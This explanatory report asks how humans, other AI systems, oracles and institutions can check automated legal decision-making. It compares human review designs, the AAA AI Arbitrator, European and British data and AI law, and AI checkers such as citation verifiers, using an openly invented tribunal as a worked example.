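# Can humans, other AI systems or oracles check an automated legal system?

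## What an automated legal system is, and what it means to check one

Automated adjudication is the use of software to draft or make decisions that settle legal claims, whether or not a human signs them. The claim might be a builder's demand for payment, a dispute over a tenant's deposit or a criminal charge. The software's outputs are the findings of fact, legal reasons and orders it produces in a case, including drafts of these. Outputs are sometimes wrong, and whoever runs the software gains power over the people whose claims it handles. Judges, arbitration bodies and researchers have therefore proposed ways to check such systems. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because "check" can mean quite different jobs.

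In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller defined adjudication as a process in which an institution guarantees the affected party a chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments. The judge at a livestock fair may be perfectly impartial but does not adjudicate in this sense, because nobody owes the cow's owner a hearing. Fuller concluded that a decision reached through argument must itself "meet the test of reason". By contrast, voters need not defend their votes, and two farmers who swap potatoes for onions need only each be content with the trade. An automated legal system's output can therefore name the right winner and still be defective, if its reasons do not hold up or if it ignores the loser's argument.

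Trials generally have two stages, as Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*. The court decides which version of the facts to believe, then applies the law to those facts and explains the result. A party who thinks the judgment is wrong can appeal, but the higher court typically reconsiders only the legal arguments and accepts the first court's findings of fact. An ordinary appeal is therefore less likely to catch a machine's mistakes about facts than its mistakes about law.

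### Degrees of automation

At the lowest degree of automation, software helps with research. It finds precedents, summarises the file or builds a chronology, and a person decides the case and writes the reasons. Australia's courts are trying to limit AI to this role. Kyrou (2026), a judge on the country's Administrative Review Tribunal, describes a guide from the chief justices that bars judges from using generative AI for decision-making but allows "supportive uses". The guide does not define those uses, and Kyrou points out that they can be hard to separate from decision-making, because a tool that makes a sentence clearer may also change its legal meaning.

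At the next level of automation, software drafts the decision and a human signs it. The human formally makes the decision, but how much they actually decide depends on how much of the file they read, and nobody can tell that from the signature.

At the third degree, the software's decision stands unless somebody asks a human to review it. Valvoda and colleagues describe one such proposal, in which software replaces judges in the lowest courts and experienced human judges hear the appeals. They add a variant in which a legal expert reviews every decision. This keeps the benefits of automation only if reviewing a judgment is cheaper and faster than writing one. Shorter reviews save more, but they are also likely to add less. At the fourth degree, no human takes part. In the most ambitious proposals that Valvoda and colleagues survey, litigants could not directly contest the machine's answer.

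By late 2026 official practice sits mostly at the two lower degrees. In England and Wales, a judicial position statement issued in October requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, according to Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*. The pilots behind it covered tasks such as summaries, transcription and chronologies. The United Arab Emirates has gone further. In September Abu Dhabi launched a platform that recommends decisions and drafts judgments for criminal courts, as WAM's *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department launches first phase of Judicial AI Platform* (2026) reports. The federal justice ministry has shown five AI agents that support five of the seven stages of a case review, up to a non-binding draft judgment, according to Khaleej Times' *Linking facts, preparing drafts* (2026). Both accounts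 rely on statements by the governments running the systems. Under American Arbitration Association rules summarised in Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026), a human arbitrator revises and issues what the AI arbitrator drafts. None of these arrangements formally lets software make the final decision, but Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, might accept automated determination of low-value civil disputes, especially where the parties agree, according to the Bulgarian news report *AI искове, AI съдия*.

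Litigants already dispute whether a human or a machine in effect made a decision that a human signed. A Canadian ruling set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone would detect such reliance in an award without obvious errors such as invented citations. Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration* describes the American case *LaPaglia v. Valve Corp.*, in which the claimant alleged that an arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role". The 29-page award came shortly after the final briefs and, according to the claimant, referred to facts that nobody had presented. The federal court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction and did not rule on the allegation.

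In *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*, Blass uses an idea from computer science that helps to decide whether it matters who wrote the award if the text would have been the same. Two systems are behaviourally equivalent when they give the same outputs for the same inputs, but what counts as an output depends on the observer. A child who takes a clean glass from the cupboard cannot tell whether a parent or a dishwasher washed it, but the parent can. When the observer is the legal system, Blass proposes appealability as the test: a difference counts if a party can appeal because of it. By analogy, the Canadian ruling treats heavy reliance on AI as a difference that counts. Blass's larger point is that litigants and the public also observe how a court reaches its decisions, so a replacement that satisfies the appeal courts may still change something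 those people care about.

### Three kinds of error

An invented tribunal, whose figures are made up throughout this report, uses AI to decide 10,000 documents-only claims a year and gets 400 (4%) wrong. One of the 400 concerns a building contract that lets the builder claim extra payment for a delay if it gives notice within 28 days after it "became aware, or ought reasonably to have become aware" of the cause. A buried pipe begins to leak on 1 March. The builder discovers the leak on 10 March and gives notice on 2 April. Both sides accept that nobody could have found the leak sooner. The system counts 32 days from 1 March and rejects the claim. The clause requires it to count from 10 March, which gives 23 days, so the notice was in time.

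This is an error in applying a rule to facts. The dates and the subtraction in the output are all correct, so a clerk who compared the output with the documents would find nothing false. To catch the mistake, a checker has to read the clause and understand which event starts the time period.

If the system had instead misread the date on the notice as 12 April, anybody could confirm the error by opening the notice. Invented citations, wrong sums and miscounted deadlines can also be checked against a record. Court rules on AI focus mainly on errors of this kind. Kyrou quotes a practice note of the Supreme Court of New South Wales that requires anyone who uses generative AI to prepare written submissions to verify that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant. A database can show whether a case exists, but deciding whether it is relevant takes some legal judgement.

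Now suppose that a routine inspection would have revealed the leak earlier. When "ought" the builder "reasonably" to have known? Two careful judges might pick different dates, and no document would show which of them was right. Law is full of contestable evaluations like this. *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?* (Chesterman, 2022) argues that early attempts to automate law failed because they treated it as the application of clear rules to agreed facts. Valvoda and colleagues add that in common law countries, a judge who decides such a point may also be making a rule for later cases. Calling an answer "wrong" here can mean little more than that it falls outside the range a competent tribunal could defend, or that the tribunal reached it without considering what a party had to say.

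Arbitration rules already make a strict distinction of this kind. According to Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration*, an arbitrator who has issued an award can typically correct only clerical, typographical, technical or computational errors, and may not decide the merits again. Under such rules, the invented tribunal could correct an error in adding up the builder's costs, but its misreading of the notice clause would stand unless a court set the award aside.

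Some mistakes also can't be found by reviewing a single case. Fuller imagined a court that holds a railway negligent for failing to build an underpass at one crossing. If that crossing is like all the others, the ruling implies that the railway should build underpasses along the whole line, and blasting accidents during construction might kill more people than die at the crossings with the existing warning signs. A reviewer who saw only the one lawsuit could find nothing wrong with any step.

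### Error checks and power checks

An error check is a step that looks for mistakes in an output and can have them corrected. Its value depends on two numbers. One is the share of wrong decisions that it catches and puts right, *c*. The other is the share of right decisions that it spoils, *f*, because checkers make mistakes as well. After the check, the invented tribunal has

400 × (1 − *c*) + 9,600 × *f*

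wrong decisions a year. A check that catches half the errors and spoils 1% of the good decisions leaves 200 + 96 = 296, which is an improvement, though a smaller one than "catches half the errors" suggests. If the same check spoiled a little over 2% of the good decisions, it would do more harm than good. Right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1, so even a small tendency to meddle with them is expensive.

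A power check is a separate body that can block or undo what the system's operator does, and that the operator cannot remove at will. An appeal court with its own budget and judges would be one. Quality control run by the operator is only an error check, however good it is, because the operator chooses what to test, decides what to do about the results and can close the team down. Suppose the tribunal's quality-control team discovers that the system misreads notice clauses, but the operator decides that reopening the old cases would cost too much and tells nobody. The builder is no better off, because the team answers to the operator.

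Chesterman makes a related argument about using AI systems to police other AI systems. He grants that they can help, for instance by running simulations with slight variations to look for bias, but he argues that self-regulation by AI has much the same limits as self-regulation by industry, so politically legitimate and accountable actors must carry out the ultimate oversight. His account of Chinese courts also suggests that an error check can add to somebody's power. Software there shows a judge similar past cases and raises an "abnormal judgment warning" when a proposed outcome departs significantly from them. The software may well catch mistakes, but it also gives whoever maintains it some influence over what judges regard as normal, and that influence needs its own power check.

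A court can also be a power check that catches hardly any errors, if it has full authority to annul the tribunal's decisions but lacks the time to read them.

### Accountability

Officials often promise that somebody will remain "accountable" for an automated decision, which is easy to promise because the word is vague. The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens gave it a narrower, testable meaning in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament or an audit office, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

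Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential to accountability, since without it the actor is merely handing over information. He counts a broad range of consequences, including fines, discipline, bad publicity, and the forum blocking or amending the actor's decision. The forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman with no enforcement powers may report to a parliament that can put pressure on a minister.

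Transparency alone does not meet this definition, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. The invented tribunal is transparent if it publishes its 4% error rate every year, but it is accountable if a court can require its head to explain why the system counted from 1 March and can then order a rehearing. The software cannot take the head's place because, although it can generate an explanation on request, a forum cannot discipline it or end its career. A person or an organisation therefore has to answer for it.

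Accountability overlaps with a power check where the forum holds a veto, but either can exist without the other. A body might block decisions without asking for an explanation. A parliamentary committee might question an operator in public and damage its reputation, but have no power to undo what the operator did.

### What "oracle" means

The word "oracle" has at least three technical senses, and confusing them makes some proposals sound stronger than they are. The sense that matters for legal checking comes from blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together. A program on a blockchain has no access to events outside the ledger, so it relies on an oracle, an outside source whose answers it accepts as settled. For example, an oracle might report that goods were delivered. In some designs, a group of validators, human or AI, votes on whether an answer stands. An answer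 that the program accepts as settled may still be false.

Theoretical computer scientists use the word "oracle" for an imaginary black box that correctly answers every question of a given type in a single step. They assume it is correct so that they can study what else would then become computable. In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions and takes no other action in the world, and it can be mistaken.

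If the tribunal had an oracle for legal claims and knew that it was always right, it would simply use the oracle to decide them. Checking the AI's outputs against the oracle would add a step without changing the final decisions, because the oracle's answer would stand whether or not the AI agreed. The only good reason to keep the AI would be cost. If the oracle's answers were very expensive, the tribunal might buy 200 a year to estimate the AI's error rate, though it would still adopt the oracle's answer in those 200 cases. So, unlike the black box, anything seriously proposed as a routine checker is either fallible or reliable only on some narrower question. A delivery sensor, for example, may settle whether the bricks arrived, but not whether the builder ought reasonably to have found the leak.

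### Four views of what should do the checking

One view is that a human with authority to change or reject the output should review each decision and take responsibility for it, as the English position statement requires. A second is to use AI checkers, which test, criticise or re-decide the first system's output and can read all 10,000 files without tiring. A third, held by supporters of oracles and validator networks, is to spread the decision among many participants so that no single reviewer or operator controls it. The fourth is institutional oversight, in which a standing body supervises the whole system through testing, audit and the power to suspend it. These approaches can be combined, but their supporters disagree about which can be relied on.

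They disagree about three things. The first, and the most empirical, is whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors. Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026) reports that Lord Sales called the gradual loss of the human ability to tell when the machine is wrong a greater long-term danger than the wrong answers themselves. The second is whether the checkers are independent. A second system that misreads notice clauses in the same way as the first will approve the decision against the builder every time. The third is who must answer to the builder, and before what forum, when a decision has passed several checks and is still wrong.

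## The case for a human who reviews and owns each decision

Most institutions that let AI draft legal decisions would tell the builder in the notice dispute that the person who signed the decision is responsible for it. Supporters of this approach think a human with authority to change or reject the output should examine it and answer for the result. They usually expect the human to catch mistakes. Many also think a human should make some decisions, however accurate the machine is, and evidence about error rates cannot settle that claim.

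### Why it should be a person

A judgment takes money or liberty from somebody, and the state will enforce it. The state acts through people it appoints under rules about who is eligible and how they can lose office. A judge has no right to give the power to decide a case to a friend, even if the friend is the better lawyer. According to the argument from public authority, giving that power to software is wrong for the same reason.

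Kyrou bases a version of this argument on the judicial oath. Australian judges and tribunal members swear to "do right to all manner of people according to law", and he argues that sharing the decision with an AI application would be inconsistent with that oath. Under the code of conduct for his tribunal's non-judicial members, they may not use generative AI for guidance on the outcome, to write any part of their reasons, or to get feedback on reasons they have already written.

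That code is so strict that it creates a problem for anyone who wants humans to review AI drafts. If a judge breaks the oath by sharing the decision, a judge who reviews and signs a machine's draft seems to break it too. The argument then supports requiring humans to write decisions rather than review them. A defender of review has to say that a judge can delegate the drafting but not the final choice. That is reasonable, since many judges already let their clerks write drafts, but it depends on the judge really making a choice when given a finished draft.

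A person can also notice things that the system was not designed to detect. Suppose the builder's file contains an email in which the owner's site manager asks the builder not to send any formal notice until the insurers have visited. A system that extracts dates and compares them with the 28-day limit might treat the email as irrelevant. An experienced construction lawyer would ask whether the owner can still rely on the time limit. Designers can add this point to the system once they know about it, but the argument for human review concerns the points that nobody has anticipated.

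Mercy is harder to design for. Many rules allow it, for example by letting a tribunal excuse a late filing, but some people think leniency only means something when it comes from someone who understands what the other person stands to lose. Kyrou reports a related argument by Robert French, a former chief justice of Australia, that resolving disputes involves recognising the dignity of the people in them and that some uses of technology may leave this out.

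Finally, a person can answer questions about a decision afterwards. The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (June 2026) gives this as a reason for keeping a human arbitrator, because AI lacks a human's "professional responsibility, or institutional accountability". In practice, hardly anyone gets to cross-examine judges, who answer for their decisions mostly by giving reasons that a higher court can examine. But those reasons are better evidence of how a case was decided if the person who signed them actually worked through them.

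### Judging the decision rather than its maker

The American law professor Eugene Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that a legal decision should be judged by its quality, not by what produced it. He thinks we should in principle accept software as a judge if it can write persuasive opinions that regularly win opinion-writing competitions against human judges, and if its operators can protect it against hacking. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) describes the test as requiring a panel of humans to find the software's opinions at least as good as a human judge's. Whether the software "really" thinks does not matter under this test. A merciful opinion can also pass if the panel finds it more convincing than a harsh one.

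This is a good reply to anyone who says that machines reason badly, because it specifies what evidence should change their minds. But persuasiveness is an imperfect measure of accuracy. A panel might well admire a clear, courteous opinion that rejects the builder's claim because 32 days had passed since 1 March. The panel would have to read the notice clause in the contract to see the mistake. The test's reliability therefore depends on the panel's access to the file and the time it has to read it.

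A system can also pass Volokh's test on a sample of decisions, so nobody may ever have looked at the builder's own decision. Volokh could fairly answer that people also trust human judges on their record. But the test does not measure the conduct of whoever runs the system, and protecting the system against hackers does not stop its operator from changing it after it has passed. A human reviewer might prevent this, but only if the operator cannot choose a more agreeable reviewer.

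Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that there is a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers several possible grounds for one, including accuracy across the whole population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the worry that automated state action is not individual enough, and harmful side effects on others. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right. In most cases he would prefer a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". This right would address due process, privacy and discrimination by setting standards for the machine.

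Huq was writing mainly about tools that make predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Calibration has a relatively clear meaning for these tools: about 30% of the people given a 30% risk should go on to reoffend. But no later event reveals whether a builder "ought reasonably" to have found a leak, so a court would have to calibrate an automated legal system against the opinions of other lawyers. Huq's challenge still applies to most of the arguments above. If the complaint is that a machine ignores evidence or gives poor reasons, it applies equally to a human who does the same, and it no longer applies once the machine stops doing so.

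The argument from public authority depends on where that authority comes from, rather than on quality. A criminal court gets its power from the state, whether or not the defendant agrees. An arbitrator gets most of their power from the parties' agreement. If two companies can agree to settle a small dispute by tossing a coin, it is hard to see why they may not agree to settle it by software, although a court might decline to enforce the result as an arbitral award. The case for requiring a human is therefore strongest in criminal courts and weakest for small commercial claims between willing parties, where Lord Sales was also most willing to relax the requirement.

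### Four designs for human review

"A human reviews it" can describe arrangements that differ in what the reviewer sees, when they see it and what they can do about it.

In the most familiar design, a human approves every draft. The reviewer gets the file and the proposed decision before anyone else sees it, and can sign it, change it or reject it. This means the reviewer can catch an error even if nobody complains. But the reviewer sees the machine's answer before forming their own. They also have little reason to expect a mistake in the next draft, because 96 of every 100 drafts in the invented tribunal are right.

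Review on request comes after the parties have received the decision. The reviewer sees the file, the output and the losing party's complaint, and can confirm the decision or replace it. The complaint tells the reviewer where to look. If a builder writes "you counted from the wrong day", the reviewer mainly has to check the date. But someone who doesn't understand the decision, or who assumes that the computer must have got the dates right, will not point out the error.

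A fresh hearing on appeal gives the case to a new decision-maker, who takes the evidence and arguments again and reaches their own conclusion. Unlike an ordinary appeal, it reopens the facts as well as the law. The new decision-maker need not see the machine's output, and if they don't, it cannot influence them. The second hearing adds delay and expense, and the first decision may remain in force against the losing party in the meantime.

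The last design sends only flagged cases to a human, before the decision goes out. The flag might come from the system's own estimate of its confidence, or from a fixed rule such as "all claims over $20,000". The reviewer has the same power as someone who approves every draft, and more time for each case. But the design works only if the right cases are flagged. A system that wrongly counts the 28 days from the event itself in every case will assign fairly high confidence to its decision in the builder's case and won't flag it.

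Suppose the invented tribunal, whose figures are all made up, can pay for 5,000 hours of human review a year. A reviewer with half an hour per file catches 25% of the errors and introduces errors into 0.5% of the correct decisions. With five hours per file, those rates are 80% and 2%, and with a full rehearing they are 90% and 2%.

| Design | Files a year | Hours per file | Wrong decisions among them | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
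|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every draft | 10,000 | 0.5 | 400 | 100 | 48 | 348 |
| Review on request | 1,000 | 5 | 200 | 160 | 16 | 256 |
| Fresh hearing on appeal | 250 | 20 | 100 | 90 | 3 | 313 |
| Review of flagged cases | 1,000 | 5 | 160 | 128 | 17 | 289 |

On these figures, having a person approve every draft does worst, even though it sounds safest. It spreads the same hours over ten times as many files as review on request, and a reviewer with half an hour per file would have to catch 48% of the errors, rather than 25%, to do as well. But review on request does better only if enough people with wrong decisions complain, and these figures assume that half do. If only 50 of the 400 complained and the other 950 requests came from people who had rightly lost, the tribunal would be left with 379 wrong decisions, more than if a person approved every draft. The choice of design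 therefore depends on who complains, how well flags work and how many errors real reviewers catch. Experiments have measured the last of these.

A tribunal can combine these designs, for example by having a human quickly approve every draft and offering a fresh hearing to anyone who objects.

### The AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator

The best-documented system in which a human approves every draft is the AI Arbitrator, run by the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and its international division, the ICDR. According to Mondaq, it launched in November 2025 after training on more than 1,500 annotated construction awards. *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that it handles two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone, with claims of up to $25,000. Both sides have to opt in.

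Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. Once the respondent has agreed to take part, the claimant has ten business days to submit arguments and evidence, the respondent has ten more to answer, and the claimant can then reply. There is no hearing. Neither the AI nor the human arbitrator may consider anything outside the submissions, so a human who notices the site manager's email can act on it only if somebody has filed it.

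Next the parties correct the system's account of the case. The American Arbitration Association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, explains that the AI summarises the claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and that the parties confirm or edit these summaries. The AI then produces an overview with the main issues and a timeline, and the parties' comments on it go to the human arbitrator. If the timeline misdated the builder's notice as 12 April, the builder could correct it at this stage. But if every date is right, the builder has nothing to correct yet, because the system has not applied the clause to those dates.

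The AI also selects the human arbitrator from the association's roster. Under the rules, if a party objects on grounds such as bias or lack of diligence, the association removes the arbitrator and the AI appoints another.

The human arbitrator's first substantive job is to review and edit the AI's summaries of the key issues. In the National Law Review's account, the arbitrator confirms the structure that the AI will use for its legal analysis. This step may help the builder most, because the AI would reach the wrong answer if the issue were "Did the builder give notice within 28 days of the leak?" The arbitrator can change it to "When did the builder become aware of the leak, or when should it have?", so that the analysis focuses on 10 March. The AI then writes an analysis of each issue, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.

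Finally, the AI drafts an award with brief reasons, and the arbitrator can "approve, edit, or rewrite any part" of it before signing. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments, unless the association extends the time in exceptional circumstances.

The parties see neither the AI's analyses nor its draft award, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unchanged. They also can't point out a mistake in the draft's reasoning until the award is final. After that, the rules allow only the usual clerical and arithmetical corrections, so a misreading of the notice clause would stand. Showing the parties the draft and giving them a few days to comment would let the people with the strongest motive to find errors look for them, though it would also invite the loser to reargue the whole case.

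#### How deep does the review have to go?

*Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (American Arbitration Association, October 2025) describes the arbitrator as "ultimately responsible for detecting and correcting any deficiencies" and as specially trained in reviewing AI analyses. The association's rules are less specific. They require the arbitrator to act diligently and in good faith, and the association can disqualify one who does not. But they don't set a minimum amount the arbitrator must read or require the arbitrator to form a view before seeing the draft. They also don't mention the edits to the key issues, and provide only that the arbitrator "may intervene to review or direct the AI as needed".

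A lawyer writing on Mondaq also criticises the association for publishing no firm guidance on how deeply the human will review the submissions and the award. He wonders what will happen once the work becomes routine, and whether experienced arbitrators will want to spend their days reading AI-written awards. The closest thing to a standard is the AAA-ICDR's general guidance on AI tools, published in March 2025. According to a summary on Mondaq, it requires arbitrators to cross-check AI outputs against primary sources and keep complete control of the decision. Cross-checking should expose an invented case or a misquoted clause, but it might not lead anyone to ask whether 1 March was the right day to start counting.

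The rules also weaken the promise that a human can answer questions afterwards. Parties who use them agree that the arbitrator and the association cannot be held liable for anything connected with the case, and that they will not call the arbitrator to testify about it. Judges and arbitrators commonly have such protection, with good reason, since a decision-maker who fears lawsuits may favour whichever party is more likely to sue. But it means that the arbitrator takes responsibility for the award mainly by signing it.

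Savings in money and time are a serious argument for accepting a lighter check. The association reports that early cases cost at least 35% less and finished 20–25% faster than its traditional documents-only arbitrations. If its own figures are roughly right, some builders with a $10,000 claim will get a briefly reviewed decision where they couldn't otherwise have afforded one at all.

In September 2025 the American Arbitration Association promised to extend the system to more industries, more types of dispute and higher-value claims in 2026. In May 2026 the law firm Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) still described the new dispute types as unspecified and due later in the year, while the National Law Review named disputes between health insurers and providers as the next planned area. The main addition so far is the Resolution Simulator, which the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced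 in March. It gives one party a non-binding prediction of how an arbitrator might decide, so there is no award for a human to review.

### What the law requires of the human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In practice, this means a human reviews the decision only on request. The regulation protects only natural persons, so a builder that trades as a company could not rely on it.

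The word "solely" weakens the rule, because an organisation might escape it by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

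The SCHUFA judgment concerned a score that one company passed to another. It does not settle what happens when a tribunal's own software drafts an award, but its reasoning may be relevant. The court looked at how much the score influenced the result, and a bank employee's formal role in making the decision did not exempt the arrangement from the rules on automated decisions. An arbitrator who signs 99 drafts out of 100 without changes might have read every file carefully and agreed with the drafts, or might have read none of the files. A court applying the SCHUFA approach to arbitration would need some way to tell which had happened.

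Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 takes a similar approach, treating a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means the automated evaluation of somebody's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act is also more permissive than the GDPR, because it generally allows significant automated decisions that do not use especially sensitive data, provided that people are told about them and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. "Meaningful" is a better word than "solely" because it rules out pure rubber-stamping, but a tribunal could not tell from the word alone whether half an hour per file is enough.

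The EU's AI Act regulates the AI system as well as the decision. Point 8 of Annex III classes AI systems as high-risk if they help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts, or if they are used similarly in alternative dispute resolution. Recital 61 excludes purely ancillary tasks, such as removing names from judgments, from this class. It also says that AI may support judges but that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but do not create duties by themselves.

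*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) summarises the duties in Articles 14 and 26. Article 14 requires designers to make effective human oversight possible. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. An amending regulation has postponed these duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

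Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that Article 14 requires a human who is able to override the system, but outsiders can't easily observe whether someone has that ability. They can see that an organisation appointed and trained someone. The European Commission's draft guidelines address part of this problem. Some systems in the Annex III areas can be exempt from the high-risk class, but under the draft, an organisation can't gain that exemption merely by adding a reviewer who is unable to overturn the output. However, a reviewer may have full power to overturn decisions and never use it, and Article 14 gives regulators no simple way to detect that.

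The Australian chief justices' guide, published in March 2026, bans AI decision-making. A court that follows it should have no AI draft of a decision, so it does not have to measure how thoroughly anyone reviewed one. But the guide still allows "supportive uses", which can also influence a decision. If software summarises the builder's file and leaves out the site manager's email, the judge may write every word of the judgment and still reach the result the summary points to. Kyrou knows of no case in which an Australian judge or tribunal member has faced criticism for using AI in a decision, so the boundary between support and decision-making remains largely untested.

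## The case for AI systems that check other AI systems

The invented tribunal can pay a person to review each draft for half an hour. A builder's file might contain a long contract, months of emails and dozens of invoices, which is more than the reviewer can read in that time. An AI checker can read every page without tiring. If the caseload doubles, the tribunal can buy more computing, which is quicker than training more construction lawyers.

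The argument from volume is strongest when machines produce the text that needs checking. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, identified over 1,000 court filings with made-up citations. They also gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 drafting tasks. The share of false citations fell from around 25% in early models to 1.23% in a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but was 6.57% in the later GPT-5.1. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify.

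Supporters add that checking is often easier than deciding. Solving a sudoku takes much longer than checking a completed grid. If legal decisions were like this, a fairly simple checker could supervise a much more capable system.

### Is checking easier than deciding?

An AI checker can catch errors that show up in a record, such as a misdated notice, a wrong sum or an invented case, without understanding the dispute.

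The misread notice clause is harder to check. Once somebody points to the words "became aware", almost anyone can confirm that the 28 days start on 10 March and not on 1 March. A checker without that hint has to work through the clause and the facts, much as the original decision-maker did, so certifying that a draft contains no mistakes of this kind is much harder than confirming a specific objection.

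The advantage mostly disappears when the question is whether the builder "ought reasonably" to have found the leak earlier. A checker can see whether the draft discusses the builder's evidence about inspections, but to judge whether the draft's date is right, it has to weigh that evidence and choose a date itself. Linna and Linna (2025) explain in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* why the usual technical improvements don't solve this. Better document retrieval doesn't help because no reference work covers what is reasonable in every context, and neither does dividing the task among several AI agents, because nobody can break "reasonable" down into well-defined factors.

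### Six designs

AI checkers differ in the information they receive and in what happens when they disagree with the draft. The last column of the table below gives a sensible default, but a tribunal could choose another.

| Design | What it receives | What it produces | If it disagrees with the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation verifier | The draft and a database of sources | A list of doubtful citations and quotations | A person opens the source |
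| Blind second decision | The file without the draft | Its own decision | A person decides the case |
| Solver | Facts taken from the file, and rules written as code | A calculated result | A person compares those facts with the file |
| Critic | The file and the draft | A list of objections | The first system revises the draft, or a person rules on the objections |
| Counterfactual test | Copies of the file with one detail changed | A comparison of the results | The operator investigates the system |
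| Debate | The file and two models' opposing arguments | A ruling by a judge, usually a third model | A person decides between the ruling and the draft |

### Checking citations and quotations

A citation verifier would pass the draft that rejects the builder's claim, because its quotations and dates all match their sources.

Verifiers make many mistakes even on the tasks that suit them. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 model-written statements of what a case had held. A GPT-5 agent with access to legal databases found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the Opus 4.8 model, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. Wrong page references were the hardest errors to find. GPT-5 found only 52.8% of them, partly because free databases often lack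 the official page numbers.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, removed that obstacle by giving the models the text of the cited page. The fourteen model configurations noticed 93–100% of the citations that Verma replaced with an unrelated case. When Verma changed only the page number, so that the passage came from the right case but didn't support the claim, the models caught 37–61% of the errors in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. They tended to accept a page because it dealt with the right topic. Human analysts agreed with Verma's labels on 84–88% of a small sample, so some of the apparent misses may be defensible. Still, the result gives little reason to hope that a verifier would happen to notice the builder's problem, because a draft that quotes a notice clause and then counts from the wrong event stays on topic throughout.

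The models that caught more errors also tended to raise more false alarms. In its extended reasoning mode, GPT-5.4 caught 60% of the citation errors in court opinions and wrongly flagged 13% of the correct citations. A checker that did as well on whole decisions would flag 240 of the 400 wrong decisions in the invented tribunal and 1,248 of the 9,600 right ones. Having a person examine each flagged file would be a good use of the checker, because the tribunal's 5,000 hours would allow more than three hours per file. If the system automatically reversed every flagged decision, the number of wrong decisions would rise from 400 to 1,408.

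### Deciding the case twice

A second model that never sees the draft can't be misled by it. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested a version of this on 100 made-up American tax cases, each with an exact answer in dollars. GPT-5 got 24 wrong on its own. They then accepted an answer only if two separate runs of GPT-5 produced the same figure, and counted the other cases as referrals to a tax professional. Wrong answers fell from 24 to 9 and correct answers from 76 to 73, with the other 18 cases referred.

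Tax calculations suit this method because two different mistakes rarely lead to the same figure. But the builder's claim either succeeds or fails, so two runs can make unrelated mistakes and still agree on the result. The tribunal could reduce this problem by also comparing intermediate findings, such as the date the 28 days started. If the first run counted from 1 March and the second from 10 March, a person would see both dates and could quickly settle the point. But if both runs counted from 1 March, which is fairly likely when they use the same model, the tribunal would be more confident in a wrong decision.

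### Law written as code

A solver reaches its answer by a different route. A language model extracts the facts, and a conventional program applies rules that somebody has written as code. Let *N* be the day of the notice, *A* the day the builder became aware of the cause of the delay, and *O* the day it ought reasonably to have become aware. The notice is in time if

*N* − min(*A*, *O*) ≤ 28

On the agreed facts, the result is 23 days and the builder wins this point. The program can't run without a date of awareness, so the system can't overlook the concept. But if the language model wrongly enters 1 March as *A*, the solver will calculate 32 days and confirm the original mistake. A programmer who misread the clause could do more damage by coding the rule to count from the leak in every case. The formula also can't supply *O* if the parties dispute it.

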